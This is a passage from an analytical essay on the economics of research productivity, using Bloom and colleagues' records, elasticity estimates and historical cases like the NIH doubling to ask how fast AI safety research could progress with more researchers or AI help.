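Even if nobody can share a theorist's thinking, other people can take over the theorist's other tasks. Alignment researchers have suggested giving theorists assistants for chores and literature searches, and on-call tutors who can explain an unfamiliar area of mathematics in an afternoon. If this raised a theorist's thinking time from 20 hours a week to 30, work that would have taken 25 years would take under 17. In Soares's fixed model, adding theorists could not save those eight years.

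Another suggestion is to form hundreds of small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, expecting about one in a hundred to succeed. A hundred teams would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 teams, or 1,200 people, a 95 per cent chance. Each team would attempt the whole problem, so the approach depends on the teams being independent.

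Collaboration might also speed up a single line of thought if the right people find each other. One researcher's untested guess, based on academic experience, is that only between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers share enough of an outlook, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive on a new problem. At 1 in 200, ten people have a one in five chance of including a good match, and a hundred people should include about 25 good matches. At 1 in 1,000, a hundred people should include about five. The number of matches grows with the number of pairs, as Brooks's communication overhead does, so a small field would get increasing returns from adding people, provided that they meet enough colleagues to discover who suits them.

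### What a serial year measures

Soares contrasts serial time with researcher-years. For human researchers, serial time is calendar time, but AI researchers could do more than a year's worth of serial thinking in a calendar year. If theory takes 25 years because each thought depends on the one before, a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person could finish in two and a half. Faster thinking would save no time if theorists are waiting for an event, such as the arrival of an AI system advanced enough to show the problem clearly. If the 25 years were 20 of thinking and five of waiting, a tenfold speed-up would cut the total to seven years, and no speed-up could cut it below five.

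The generational delay is harder to classify. In one sense a new generation takes only months, because developers can train a new model in that time. But each model learns from what previous researchers wrote, and may inherit the concepts it ought to replace. An AI system that could do the work of an Einstein might also be so dangerous that people would need the theory before they built it.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

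Mathematics now offers a partial test of how much AI can shorten theoretical work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. By contrast, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

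The result most relevant to Soares is a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The model's proof uses a new kind of code with a strange recursive construction, so it seems to have needed a new concept as well as long calculation. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

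Decades without a solution are therefore poor evidence that a problem needs decades of thought. It is much less clear how many steps the model saved, because it could draw on everything mathematicians had already published. Aaronson says many of his colleagues had been closing in on another problem in the release. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denies this. The three-hour figure also measures computing time, and doesn't show whether the model followed one line of thought for a long time or many at once.

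Still, most of these problems had precise statements before the model began. Alignment theorists are still looking for the right concepts, and no known theorem would establish that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. The release is good evidence about the parts of alignment theory that people can turn into exact conjectures, but weak evidence about the rest. The evidence about the rest would be stronger if the model had chosen its own questions. Several mathematicians suspect that it did, because some questions are so specialised that they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

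Much else remains unverified. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI says the model failed to solve thousands of problems but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of theory it still fails at.

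A Lean certificate doesn't settle everything, either. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports this finding and adds that OpenAI was withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while five physicists examined it. According to OpenAI's dates, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model wrote that proof by 9 September and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October. Computer checking thus took more than five weeks, before any outside expert had read the proof.

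If AI does for alignment theory what it may have done for mathematics, the slow part will be understanding the results. That work can be split among many people. If a specialist needed two months for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, the whole set would take about 120 person-years, but 719 specialists could finish it in two months. In practice, the limit is the supply of specialists. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alignment would need such readers even more, because Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but people have to judge whether the definitions describe a real AI system.

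### When to start

In a 2014 essay on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), Ord gives serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, as a reason to begin deep research early. But it is the consideration he is least certain of, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord generally prefers to leave research on specific risks until later. Someone who works decades ahead may study the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools will make easy. He thinks it plausible that such research is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He thinks people working early can achieve more by choosing a direction, training and recruiting, and that an hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. He makes an exception for early research that reveals whether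 a risk is real or gives the subject academic standing.

A reader replying to the Global Priorities Project version of the essay argued that research itself recruits people, because they join fields that have interesting results. Another reader pointed out that whoever starts early does a larger share of the total, and a third answered that an early starter merely takes the easy problems and leaves harder ones for everyone else. That objection holds if the problems are separate, but if each step depends on the one before it, finishing the first step early lets everyone begin the second sooner.

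Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. A 25-year theoretical project begun in 2014, when he was writing, would end in 2039, a year before that date, but one begun in October 2026 would end in 2051. His worry about choosing the wrong problem is less of an obstacle than it seems, because such long projects need so few people. If only one in ten early directions were right, 40 theorists each pursuing a different direction would on average include four pursuing a right one.

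Better tools are a more serious reason to wait. Suppose AI that does theory ten times as fast as people arrives in five years. If people start a 25-year project today, they would have 20 years of work left when the AI arrives, and it would finish that work in two years, seven years from now. If nobody starts until the AI arrives, the project would be finished in seven and a half years. Five years of human work would therefore bring the answer forward by only six months. If AI doesn't help with conceptual work, the same early start would bring it forward by the full five years. Starting now would also leave the field with some people who know the problem well enough to judge what an AI system writes about it.

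## Long-run records of research output per researcher

To see how progress per researcher has changed over decades, economists need a measure of progress, a measure of research effort, and good reason to think the effort caused the progress. Few fields offer all three. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes Bloom and colleagues on the cases they had to abandon. One was the falling price of light. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and Bloom and colleagues did not know how to count all the relevant research. The cases they completed cover computer chips, four crops, several areas of medicine, a sample of American firms and the US economy as a whole.

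### How Bloom and colleagues measured productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers behind it. If 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later it takes 200 researchers to do the same, research productivity has halved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" mostly counts researchers indirectly, by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. If such a graduate earns $50,000, a company that spends $50 million on research has 1,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money went on equipment. One advantage of this method is that less able researchers, who usually earn less, each count as less than one. Dividing by wages also corrects for rising pay. A fixed team costs more as the economy advances, so dividing growth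 by dollars would show falling productivity even if the same number of people kept up the same growth.

The main results in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assume no duplication of effort (λ = 1), because wages already adjust for talent, economists disagree about the right value, and a lower value would shrink the decline in productivity without reversing it. At λ = 0.5, for example, an 18-fold rise in researchers would count as about a fourfold rise in effort. The paper also says λ is likely to be lower in the short run, because a field that doubled within a year would suffer more duplication and take on weaker recruits than one that doubled gradually. This matters for AI safety research, where people often propose rapid growth.

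### What the records show

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
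| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The best-known result concerns Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Other reasonable methods gave increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending would have given a 347-fold increase, because Intel did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Measuring the growth of safety research by the staff of one successful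 AI company could exaggerate it as much.

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year, while spending on better seeds rose much faster. The resulting declines in research productivity are smaller if research on pesticides and herbicides also counts as effort. On this broader measure, research productivity fell 12-fold for corn but rose by 1.3 per cent a year for cotton, the one clear exception in the crop data.

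For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved. They had no record of spending by disease, so they counted scientific publications as the input. Productivity in cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. A field's output per researcher can therefore improve for a decade before it starts to fall, and the cancer data up to 1985 gave no sign of the decline that followed.

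The firm records are less reliable but broader. Research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent of the firms, by about 10 per cent a year on average. These are all studies of existing products, but an economy can also grow by inventing new ones, as it did with electricity and then semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the whole US economy, using total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Most of that fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, since growth slowed by less than half. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

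### From falling productivity to β

In each of these records, dividing the growth rate of effort by the growth rate of output gives β/λ. For the US economy, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year and total factor productivity by about 1.4 per cent, so β is 3.1 if λ is 1, or about 2.3 if λ is 0.75.

For chips, research effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year and chip density by 35 per cent, which makes β only 0.2. The averages for the four crops imply a much higher β, about 4 if only seed research counts and about 2 if crop protection research counts too.

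How fast research productivity falls is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a field gets harder. Productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year in chips and 5.1 per cent in the economy as a whole. But chips also advanced enormously in that time, and each doubling of chip density took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If β is 3.1, an economy that doubled its total factor productivity would need almost nine times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because the industry greatly expanded its research.

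### Why use percentage growth?

Everything above depends on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose ten researchers add one unit a year to a technology. They improve it by 10 per cent a year when it is at 10 units, but by only 1 per cent when it reaches 100. Each researcher still adds the same amount, yet research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen tenfold. This is the case where β equals 1 in the idea production function.

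Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, found it odd to use percentage growth as the benchmark. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, points out that 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. An early draft of the study put the rise in researchers at 25-fold, so 25 times as many people were now adding 32 million times as much density with each doubling, or more than a million times as much per researcher. He questioned the benchmark again later that year in *Should-Read* (2017).

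In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that the measured trend in research productivity depends on how much each idea is assumed to add. They calculate that productivity in chip research rose 64,197-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage. Both assumptions fit the same history of transistor counts, so the data do not show which is right.

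DeLong's objection overturns the most famous example, chips, but not most of the others, because the choice between proportional and absolute gains matters far less outside chips. Total factor productivity in the United States rose a little less than threefold over the period, so measuring absolute gains would reduce the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 15-fold. If a crop gains the same number of bushels every year while research effort rises 23-fold, the gain per researcher falls 23-fold, so research productivity falls even if yields grew linearly rather than exponentially, as Guzey and colleagues object.

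Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues change the definition of an idea from case to case. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured gains in life expectancy in years rather than percentages, because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years per decade. The critics argue that if economists always choose the scale on which past progress looks steady, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. They show that medical productivity between 1975 and 2006 fell 1.9-fold if ideas raise life expectancy by a percentage, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy is the logarithm of the number of ideas.

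That last scale doesn't support the optimistic reading, though. It assumes that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before, which moves the growing difficulty out of the productivity figure and into the definition of an idea. A patient wants the extra year, however many ideas it takes. The critics are right that the word "ideas" overstates what is being measured, and Bloom and colleagues themselves say that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The figure still shows how much research effort it takes to keep up a particular pace of progress, but that is useful only to somebody who needs that pace.

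### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort and growth, but not the ideas that research produces. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to measure those ideas by matching patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. They confirm that research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per research dollar rose, as did patents weighted by later citations and breakthrough patents.

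Earlier studies had found the opposite partly because they looked at firms listed on the stock market. Patents per research dollar did fall among those firms, but their share of all patents also fell, from 63 to 55 per cent. Manufacturers, which dominate the older research surveys, saw their share of breakthrough patents fall from 73 to 12 per cent. Fort and colleagues then tested whether patents had stopped producing growth. They found that firms with faster-growing patent stocks still had faster-growing sales per worker, and that this relationship had not weakened over time. The growth that patents did not explain had declined, especially after 2002. Regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers from other firms' ideas might account for this decline.

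Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because many ideas are never patented, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can alter the count without any change in research. Even so, the study weakens the inference that ideas are scarce because growth is slow. Fort and colleagues add that a separate β for each sector and period can fit any history, so β summarizes what happened more than it describes a law about ideas.

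Safety research could easily show the same split. Researchers might publish more useful results each year while deployed systems got no safer, because companies were slow to adopt the results or released new systems too quickly. Hiring more researchers would do little to fix that. Anyone who estimates research productivity from the safety of deployed systems should first check whether companies are using the research.

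Growth need not stop even if ideas are getting harder to find. The blog post *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* says that readers from outside economics have misunderstood the study. In the US, productivity per researcher fell 41-fold, but the economy kept growing because research effort kept rising. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate. A whole country will eventually run short of people to move into research, but a small field can recruit from neighbouring fields for a long time. Recruitment would therefore not be a great problem for safety research if it needed to double only every 13 years.

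### Estimates for software and AI

Software research seems closer to safety research than corn research does, since both involve small teams, computer experiments and quick changes of method. Erdil and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate the returns to software research effort, using examples that include the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They measure Stockfish's progress by how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one.

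The research input for such estimates is hard to measure. For Stockfish, the right measure might be the number of people who work on leading chess programs, or the number who work on any game-playing program. In a new field, the narrower group starts from almost nothing and grows much faster, so the choice greatly changes the estimate. Some of the progress that the estimate attributes to people may also have come from computing power for experiments. Progress also comes in jumps, such as when the developers added neural networks to Stockfish in 2020, which a smooth equation would have to attribute to steady effort.

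Erdil and colleagues suggest testing any measure of research effort by checking whether an equation that includes it fits the history of progress better than one with λ set to zero, in which effort has no effect. Often no available measure passes. This doesn't show that researchers contribute nothing, because when effort and progress both rise smoothly, a trend line through progress fits about as well as any explanation of it, and a statistician cannot separate the effect of more people from the passage of time. Estimating what people add requires cases in which effort changed sharply, so that one can check whether progress changed too.

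Cunningham and colleagues report that this work and a 2025 study by Eth and Davidson both broadly conclude that, with fixed research effort and no help from AI, the percentage rate of progress in software and AI algorithms falls. In the notation used here, this means β is above zero. The size of β matters more than its sign, and Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough estimate of it in their own September 2026 review.

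It uses the same ratio, with algorithmic efficiency as its measure of A. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. For research effort, it averages the growth of the inputs, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so it estimates that effort also tripled each year. The returns to research, λ/β, are therefore ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1.

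If λ is 1, β is also 1, and each unit of effort adds a constant absolute amount of efficiency. AI algorithms would then be exactly on the boundary between DeLong's view and that of Bloom and colleagues. They also illustrate Guzey's complaint. If effort triples every year while the percentage rate of progress stays the same, research productivity falls by two-thirds every year, far faster than in chips, yet almost nobody would conclude that AI research is running out of ideas.

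The answer of 1 depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. The lowest applies to the initial training of small models, and the highest to the whole process of building a model. The table shows what each estimate would imply. The middle column applies if one counts only staff and uses the low estimate of staff growth.

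| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β if effort doubles each year | λ/β if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

AI companies hold most of the data that would narrow this range. Outsiders don't know how research budgets divide between salaries, experiments and running AI assistants, and they have only uncertain estimates of the computing power used for models since 2024. Headcounts include employees who aren't researchers. Total spending is an alternative measure, but nobody has a suitable price index for a budget in which chips get rapidly cheaper and salaries do not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap substitute for experiments, in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing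 power, or both, and safety teams could already answer the same questions.

The ratio also assumes steady growth, which may have ended. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. When effort suddenly grows faster, progress takes time to respond, so the ratio temporarily understates returns. If effort went from tripling every year to growing tenfold every year, measured returns would immediately drop from 1 to about 0.5, even though true returns had not changed.

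### What carries over to safety research

A safety organisation deciding whether to double its staff can't read the answer off any of these records, because they don't reveal λ. The growing difficulty of the field also matters less over a short period than one might expect. Suppose a field doubles over two years and its research productivity falls as fast as it did in chips. Difficulty would take away about 13 per cent of each researcher's output. Duplication at λ = 0.5 would take away 29 per cent. (A field that grows this quickly may use up its easy results faster than chip research did, so the 13 per cent could be too low.)

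Output per safety researcher may not be falling yet. In cancer research it rose for a decade before falling, and a new technique could help safety research as neural networks helped Stockfish. Better AI tools could also raise measured output. However, a count that leaves out early academic work on related problems would understate past effort and make any decline look too steep. Even if measured productivity in safety were falling, that would be weak evidence against hiring. When a field grows by 20 per cent a year and progresses at a steady percentage rate, its measured productivity falls by about 17 per cent a year, whatever its β.

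The long-run records are much more relevant if safety has to keep pace with increasingly capable AI. Percentage growth is then the right benchmark, because the danger also grows by a percentage. Suppose AI systems would become twice as dangerous each year without further protection, so research must halve the hazard each year to keep the risk constant. Research effort then has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) a year. The table applies the returns from three of the records to a field that starts with 1,000 researchers and grows just fast enough to keep the risk constant.

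| Returns like those in | λ/β | Growth in effort needed each year | Effort after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | 1.15-fold | 2,000 researchers |
| AI algorithms | 1 | 2-fold | 32,000 researchers |
| The US economy | 0.32 | 8.6-fold | 46 million researchers |

Any field could manage the growth in the top row. The growth in the middle row would be very hard to achieve by adding people alone, though AI assistants and chips also count as effort. If safety research resembled the US economy, no hiring plan would work, and only slower AI development or a lasting solution would keep the risk from rising. Nobody knows which row is closest to safety research, but the rows differ so much that even a crude measurement of safety progress would be useful.

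The yearly doubling of danger is an assumption and could be too low. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the productivity gain per point at 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. If it passes 15 per cent, AI capabilities could improve faster each year without any growth in staff or chips. A safety field that grew at a constant rate could then fall behind even if its returns to research effort were as good as those in computer chips.

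## Estimates of what extra researchers add at a given time

Long-run records give only the ratio λ/β, so economists need other evidence to estimate λ itself. Most have fitted the idea production function to statistics on countries, industries or firms, and they usually find a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Others have studied occasions when the number of researchers, or the money to pay them, changed within a few years. These studies provide more information about jobs and wages than about discovery, although sudden changes should be better evidence for λ than fitted equations.

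### Estimates from fitted equations

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, carried out a meta-analysis of published estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to research resources. They tested whether journals had favoured statistically significant results and looked for features of the studies that might explain why the estimates differ so much. The average estimate was about 0.2, the same figure that Sequeira and Neves (2018) had reported in a working paper. If λ is 0.2, doubling research effort speeds a field up by only 15 per cent, and doubling its speed takes 32 times the effort.

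Estimates were higher in studies that measured research resources by labour and in studies that used instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is something that changes research effort for reasons unrelated to how the research is going, such as a change in tax law. Ordinary regressions tend to understate an effect when the data on its cause are inaccurate, and a good instrument corrects this. Both findings suggest that 0.2 is too low for the effect of adding researchers. However, Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, which usually makes a published average too high. Estimates were also lower in studies restricted to rich countries, where most research takes place.

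The individual studies give a better idea of the spread. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists several in an appendix. Michael Porter and Scott Stern (2000) compared countries in the OECD, most of which are rich. Yasser Abdih and Frederick Joutz (2006) used long time series. Samuel Kortum (1992 and 1993), Bronwyn Hall and colleagues (1988), and Ariel Pakes and Zvi Griliches (1984) used American data. All of them measured output in patents.

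| Study | Elasticity to research effort (λ) | Elasticity to existing ideas (1−β) |
|---|---|---|
| Abdih and Joutz | 0.21 | 1.44 |
| Porter and Stern, basic equation | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Porter and Stern, with international spillovers and changes over time | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Porter and Stern, with spillovers by region, language and trade | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
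| Kortum, 1992 | 0.13 to 0.20 | not estimated |
| Kortum, 1993 | 0.12 to 0.30 | not estimated |
| Hall and colleagues | 0.16 to 0.34 | not estimated |
| Pakes and Griliches | 0.56 | not estimated |

The right-hand column measures how much existing knowledge helps with new discoveries, not λ, although its numbers look more like the values of λ that people usually assume. Abdih and Joutz's 1.44 in that column would mean that a field with a constant staff makes faster and faster percentage progress forever, which is hard to believe of any field with a long history. Porter and Stern's second row shows that estimates of λ also depend on the equation used. They studied the same group of countries and got values from 0.30 to 0.85 by changing the equation.

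Hall and colleagues, like Pakes and Griliches, related a company's patents to its research spending. A company that doubles its research budget may patent a smaller share of what it finds or pay its scientists more. Either would make the elasticity lower than the effect of extra researchers on discoveries. A company's records also omit the help its discoveries give competitors and the loss when a competitor has already found the same thing. The elasticity for one company could therefore be higher or lower than the elasticity for its whole field.

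### Computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues also made their own estimate, using a part of AI research where progress has a clear measure. They collected data on 151 image classification and object detection models published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they estimated the computing power used in training and the research skill of the team. To estimate skill, they used the members' publications, citations and institutions, and a neural network trained to predict how papers by such teams would fare. They then compared models from the same twelve-month period, when every team could draw on roughly the same published knowledge.

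For the two tasks together, the elasticity of progress was 0.26 with respect to research skill (standard error 0.07) and 0.14 with respect to computing power. By these figures, doubling research labour with the same computing power would speed up progress by 20 per cent, and doubling both would speed it up by 32 per cent. The labour elasticity ranged from 0.18 to 0.42, depending on the task and the length of the comparison period.

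This is closer to safety research than any of the patent studies, and it separates the contribution of people from that of chips. But it compares teams with each other, so it can show that a stronger team produced a better model than a weaker team did in the same year. λ describes how much faster computer vision as a whole would have advanced with twice as many teams. Some of the extra teams would have had the same ideas as the existing ones, and a comparison between teams cannot detect that loss. It also does not capture how much the other teams learned from each model.

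### Why duplication and growing difficulty look alike

The estimates vary so much partly because the usual data barely distinguish λ from β. In logarithms, the idea production function becomes

ln(growth rate of A) = ln α + λ·ln S − β·ln A

Estimating λ requires observing how the growth rate responds to research effort, S, while the level of progress, A, stays constant. In most fields, however, S and A rise together. Suppose that S has grown 16-fold, A has grown fourfold, and the field's percentage growth rate is the same as at the start. This history fits λ = 1 and β = 2, in which case the added researchers multiplied the growth rate by 16 and the harder problems divided it by 16. It fits λ = 0.2 and β = 0.4 equally well, in which case both factors were about 1.7.

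A regression on such data relies on small departures from the trend, where errors in measurement and timing matter most. An error in one exponent also causes an error in the other. If the estimates show problems hardly getting harder, they will also show additional researchers hardly helping, because if they helped much, growth should have accelerated. That may explain part of the low average for λ. A companion meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira, which Erdil and colleagues summarise, found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, much weaker than the long-run records for crops or the American economy imply.

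Progress can also attract researchers. Many people joined computer vision after 2012 because a breakthrough had made the field exciting. In such cases, the regression overestimates what extra researchers add, because it includes progress that began before they arrived. It underestimates their effect when governments fund research on a disease because progress has stalled.

### Three-quarters as an assumption

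Because the data leave λ so uncertain, people who need a value usually choose one. Bloom and colleagues used 3/4 in an alternative version of their calculations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts this value and acknowledges that it is an assumption, since λ is hard to separate from β. It also describes 3/4 as conservative and cites work by Charles Jones and John Williams that gives some evidence for a λ above 0.5. However, 3/4 looks high compared with a meta-analytic average of 0.2. Besiroglu and colleagues used 2/5 in their illustrations after reviewing the studies in the table above.

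The value chosen for λ can change a conclusion. In one scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, total research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade once AI systems match human researchers. With λ at 0.75, this produces more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in ten years. If λ is 0.5, and β is adjusted so that the equation still fits the twentieth century, the same growth in effort produces about 220 years' worth. If λ is 0.2, it produces about 60. The paper's central claim, that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade, therefore holds in this scenario when λ is 0.5 but not when it is 0.2.

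The same work gives a better argument for a high λ, based on research by Ekerdt and Wu. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession has to recruit people less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to this fall in average ability. A field with a measured λ of 0.5 might therefore have a λ of about 0.75 if its recruits were as able as its existing staff. The argument applies to copies of an AI model, which are all equally able, and to any small field that recruits from a large pool of strong candidates.

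### Soviet mathematicians and German chemists

A sudden arrival of researchers should help separate the two exponents, because S jumps before A has had time to change. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the best-known case in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the country broke up, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed in isolation and was strong in some specialities and weak in others, so the newcomers entered some fields in large numbers and others hardly at all. This let Borjas and Doran compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not.

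The Americans in the overlapping fields published less after 1992 than the comparison group. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics had grown much.

This is weak evidence that λ is close to zero, because American universities created few new posts for the newcomers and leading journals printed few extra pages. If an arriving mathematician takes a post that an American would have held, the number of working mathematicians stays the same, and so should their output. The study also looks at total output, but competition for posts and journal space determined that total. The émigrés had already been working as mathematicians in Moscow and Leningrad,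 so their move did not increase the number of mathematicians in the world. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis later used the same event to study the size of research teams.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Borjas and Doran as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research, but their findings support that claim poorly. The other study it cites there, *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014), supports it much better. It examined chemists who fled to the United States after the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists in 1933. American patenting rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' specialities than in those of other German chemists.

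Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to those fields, not from greater productivity among inventors already there. The émigrés therefore raised output largely by drawing in other people, and the 31 per cent cannot be converted into a λ without knowing how much the total number of researchers rose. The contrast with mathematics still matters, because a newcomer adds much more where the field can expand than where newcomers and incumbents compete for the same positions. Patent offices do not cap the number of patents they grant, and American chemical companies could hire more people if there was profitable work for them to do.

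### When the money doubles

Funders more often set a budget than a headcount. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.7 billion to about $27 billion. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the increase was about two-thirds. The budget then stopped growing and began to fall in real terms.

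Universities had responded to the boom by building laboratories and taking on junior researchers, who soon needed grants of their own. The share of applications that were funded fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 20 per cent in 2006. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009) argued that the abrupt rise and halt had harmed young scientists in particular, and that a gradual increase would have been better. But the success rate measures competition for money, and it would have fallen even if the additional scientists were making discoveries at the usual pace.

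There is less evidence on total output. The biophysicist Frederick Sachs, writing in *The Scientist* in 2007, asked why more funding had not meant more publications. One answer is that λ is low. Another is that doubling the NIH budget raised total funding for biomedical research by much less. Hamilton Moses and colleagues (2005) estimated in *JAMA* that the NIH paid for 28 per cent of American biomedical research in 2003, while industry paid for more than half. If the NIH budget had only kept pace with costs after 1998, the national total in 2003 would have been about 11 per cent lower. The extra money would have sped up research by about 6 per cent with a λ of 0.5, and by a little over 2 per cent with a λ of 0.2. A gain of either size, spread over several years, would be very hard to see in a count of papers that was already rising.

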